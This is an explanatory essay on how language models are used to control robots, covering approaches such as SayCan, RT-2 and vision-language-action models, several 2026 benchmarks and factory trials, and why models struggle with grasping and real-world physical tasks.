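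In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He thought evolution had refined these skills for so long that people no longer notice how hard they are. A shortage of data explains the gap better than a difference in computation does, since people have written trillions of words but have rarely recorded the pressure in their fingertips. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives a common version of Moravec's paradox, in which reasoning takes little computation and sensorimotor skill takes a lot. This version fits current systems poorly, because the best reasoning models need data centres and some robot-control models run on the robot itself.

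### How a language model controls a robot

A language model produces tokens, so other software has to turn them into movement. In the simplest arrangement, the model only chooses the next step. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes Google's SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps such as getting a rag. For each skill on a fixed list, SayCan multiplied the probability the language model gave that skill by a learned estimate of whether the robot could do it from where it was.

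Suppose the language model, drawing on text, gives "pick up the rag" a score of 0.6, but the feasibility score, which comes from robot experience, is only 0.1 because the rag is in another room. "Go to the kitchen" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The robot multiplies the two scores for each action, getting 0.06 for the rag and 0.27 for the kitchen, so it goes to the kitchen.

A model can also write a program that reads the camera and moves the motors, an approach called "code as policy". Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* reports that on some handling tasks, coding models with supporting software beat models trained to control movement. Or the model can look at a picture, reply with the exact position the gripper should move to, and then look at a new picture. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at this, though it pauses for seconds between movements.

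The other option is to train the model further on robot data. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2 by turning movements into tokens. It described each movement with a few numbers, such as how far the hand should travel in each direction, how it should turn and how far the gripper should close. It divided the range of each number into 256 steps and gave each step a token. During training, the model received a camera picture and an instruction and predicted the tokens for the movement in a recorded demonstration. Wrong predictions were penalized in the same way as when predicting words. On a real robot, software turned the predicted tokens back into movement. Developers call a model trained this way a vision-language-action model.

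RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, although no demonstration had taught it to. Its training on text and pictures from the web let it use the movements in its demonstrations in new ways, but didn't teach it new movements. An engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that someone typically demonstrates a single task by operating the robot by remote control hundreds of times.

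### Finding a toy penguin

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had an OpenAI model control a small two-wheeled robot with a front camera. At each step, the model received a picture, wrote a few sentences of reasoning and chose one command, either to drive forwards or backwards for a number of seconds or to turn by a number of degrees. It then received a new picture, along with all the earlier pictures and reasoning, and continued until it declared the mission accomplished.

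The model had to find a plush penguin and touch it. It succeeded in four of five trials, and in the other the robot got stuck against a table leg. In one run, the robot drove 60 centimetres and lost sight of the penguin, which had been on its left. The model inferred that the penguin was now outside the picture to the left and turned 25 degrees towards it.

Knocking the penguin over was harder. The model succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin but didn't topple it in one, and never found it in the other two. In one success, the model hit the penguin, backed up to check whether it had fallen, and hit it again when it hadn't. The model often drove forwards before it was facing the penguin, which made it approach in a spiral, and once it headed for a different penguin in the background.

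Spinelli and Martins conclude that a model can develop some physical understanding without a body. Ten trials are too few to establish much, and they assume, rather than show, that GPT-5.1 had no robot or simulator data in its training. They also see signs that the model was aware of the robot's body, but the model had information about which way each command would move the robot, and working out where the penguin had gone took only a little geometry. Still, the model used that geometry to move the robot usefully, which is weak evidence against Spiegel's suspicion that such models have learned only rules about symbols.

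### Driving a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test in which nine models each drove a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models wrote and ran code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

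GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model always walked to its goal without disturbing a package. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

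Much of the difficulty was in grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports that whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. The results also resemble Moravec's paradox, since small children can put socks in a washing machine before they can add on an abacus, but pressing a piano key and sliding a bead are easy movements too. In a separate test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. They couldn't reliably turn this verbal information into careful handling, as we would expect if LeCun is right about unwritten knowledge.

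### How much of the movement the model controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, found that a model's success depends heavily on how much of the movement it has to control. Models that moved a simulated robot arm directly completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the ground.

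The models did much better with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because some overrode good proposals. On three new tasks, MolmoAct alone failed every time, but Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them with its help. Robot training had given MolmoAct movements that worked in familiar situations, and the strongest language model could sometimes detect when those movements were no longer suitable.

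GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, suggest a similar division of strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones. The best robot-trained models did the reverse. Astra briefly ranked first overall, but might not have if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

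*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in 1991 against starting with symbols, as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." His claim fits the results on balance and grip, but if deciding what to do in an unfamiliar situation counts as a hard problem of robotics, it doesn't fit the results on the number tiles or MolmoAct's three new tasks.

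### Models trained on robot data

Google's Gemini Robotics models start from a language model that has also learned from images, sound and video. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first version as Gemini 2.0 with physical action added as a new kind of output. In later versions, a reasoning model plans the steps and an action model moves the robot. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a smaller version can typically adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. So the shortage of robot data may matter less once a model has learned from other robots.

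The table gives some of the success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, that Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

A system that unscrews a bulb 92% of the time can reliably recognise bulbs and work out which way they turn. Screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, and general knowledge about bulbs helps little with that.

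In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version. It was trained on demonstrations on real robots, thousands of simulated trials that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generated from camera recordings, and 5,000 hours of touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Google DeepMind tried it on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot test.

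If that rate applies to each bracket, the robot would get a whole tray of ten right on the first try only about two thirds of the time, though it could correct some of its mistakes. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes Parada as saying that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks. The factory result is good evidence that a system built on a language model can do useful physical work, but weaker evidence of generality, because the robot had several weeks of extra training. It also doesn't show how much learning from text helped. Measuring that would require training a similar model that had never learned from text on the same robot data.

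Gemini Robotics combines text, vision and action, an approach Spiegel expected to fail in the near term. It can now tie knots and serve food with tongs, so two of his three example tasks look less far off. The third, repairing a car, is still much harder than the bracket sorting it can do.

### Whether the model is to blame

A robot can fail because of the model, the software that connects the model to it, its hardware or a lack of practice. *AGI is Here* argues that the connecting software, more than the models, keeps chatbots from making a peanut butter sandwich. An experiment by Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong describes, gives this some support. Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and a typical attempt took 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once,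 it succeeded in all 10, and a typical attempt took 4 minutes.

Berman and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting models move a cursor over the gripper camera's picture to ask what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. The missing information was already in the camera's view, and a person could have judged the distance by eye, so the model's earlier failures were partly due to its vision.

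Replacing images with text descriptions doesn't always help models with physical tasks. When Berman and colleagues replaced pictures with detailed descriptions, older Claude models did better, presumably because they had trouble reading the pictures, but two newer ones did slightly worse. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that the data company Toloka found a larger difference on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on an object-selection test when it used camera images, but only 25% of the time on an easier test when it used text descriptions and chose from ready-made movements. The available movements also differed between the tests, so the descriptions may not explain the whole drop.

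Better hardware would have helped in some cases. A touch sensor, for example, might have helped the robot that got stuck against the table leg. But practice can sometimes replace a missing sense. The engineer in Scientific American expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but then learned that the company Physical Intelligence had taught its robots to do both with only cameras and more demonstrations.

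Lack of practice is also the most likely reason for the failures with laundry. Five practice runs are few compared with the thousands of hours a four-year-old has spent handling things. However, more runs might not be enough. Berman and colleagues had models plan a walk along a course from a map, without a camera. A few practice runs helped on a short course, but neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever finished a longer one, even after 20 runs. A child gets better at handling socks without anyone retraining the child's brain, so if engineers must retrain a model for each new skill, that is also a shortcoming of the model.

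### From simulation to the real world

Simulations can make language models look more capable than they are. Berman and colleagues paused their simulation while a model was thinking. Controlling the legged robots directly in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. A robot that reacts this slowly falls over, although the same delay wouldn't stop a model from finishing a proof. Separate software can handle balance instead, as it did in the humanoid test. Using it seems fair in a test of intelligence, since people don't think through every correction to their balance either.

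Trials with a real four-legged robot mostly agreed with the simulations but produced some surprises. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but wrongly judged that it was out of the way, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. No model completed a lap of the office corridors. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do better.

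A simulation leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, much as text leaves out what writers take for granted. Understanding Robots gives the example of Fetch Robotics, which simulated a warehouse where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and the company's software performed very differently as a result. Apptronik says its Apollo 2 robot lost very little performance when it moved to the Mercedes-Benz factories, but production lines are much more predictable than homes, and the robot had trained for that job. Astra's 61 successes are therefore better evidence that it can plan and adapt to a new layout than that it could do the same chores in a stranger's kitchen.
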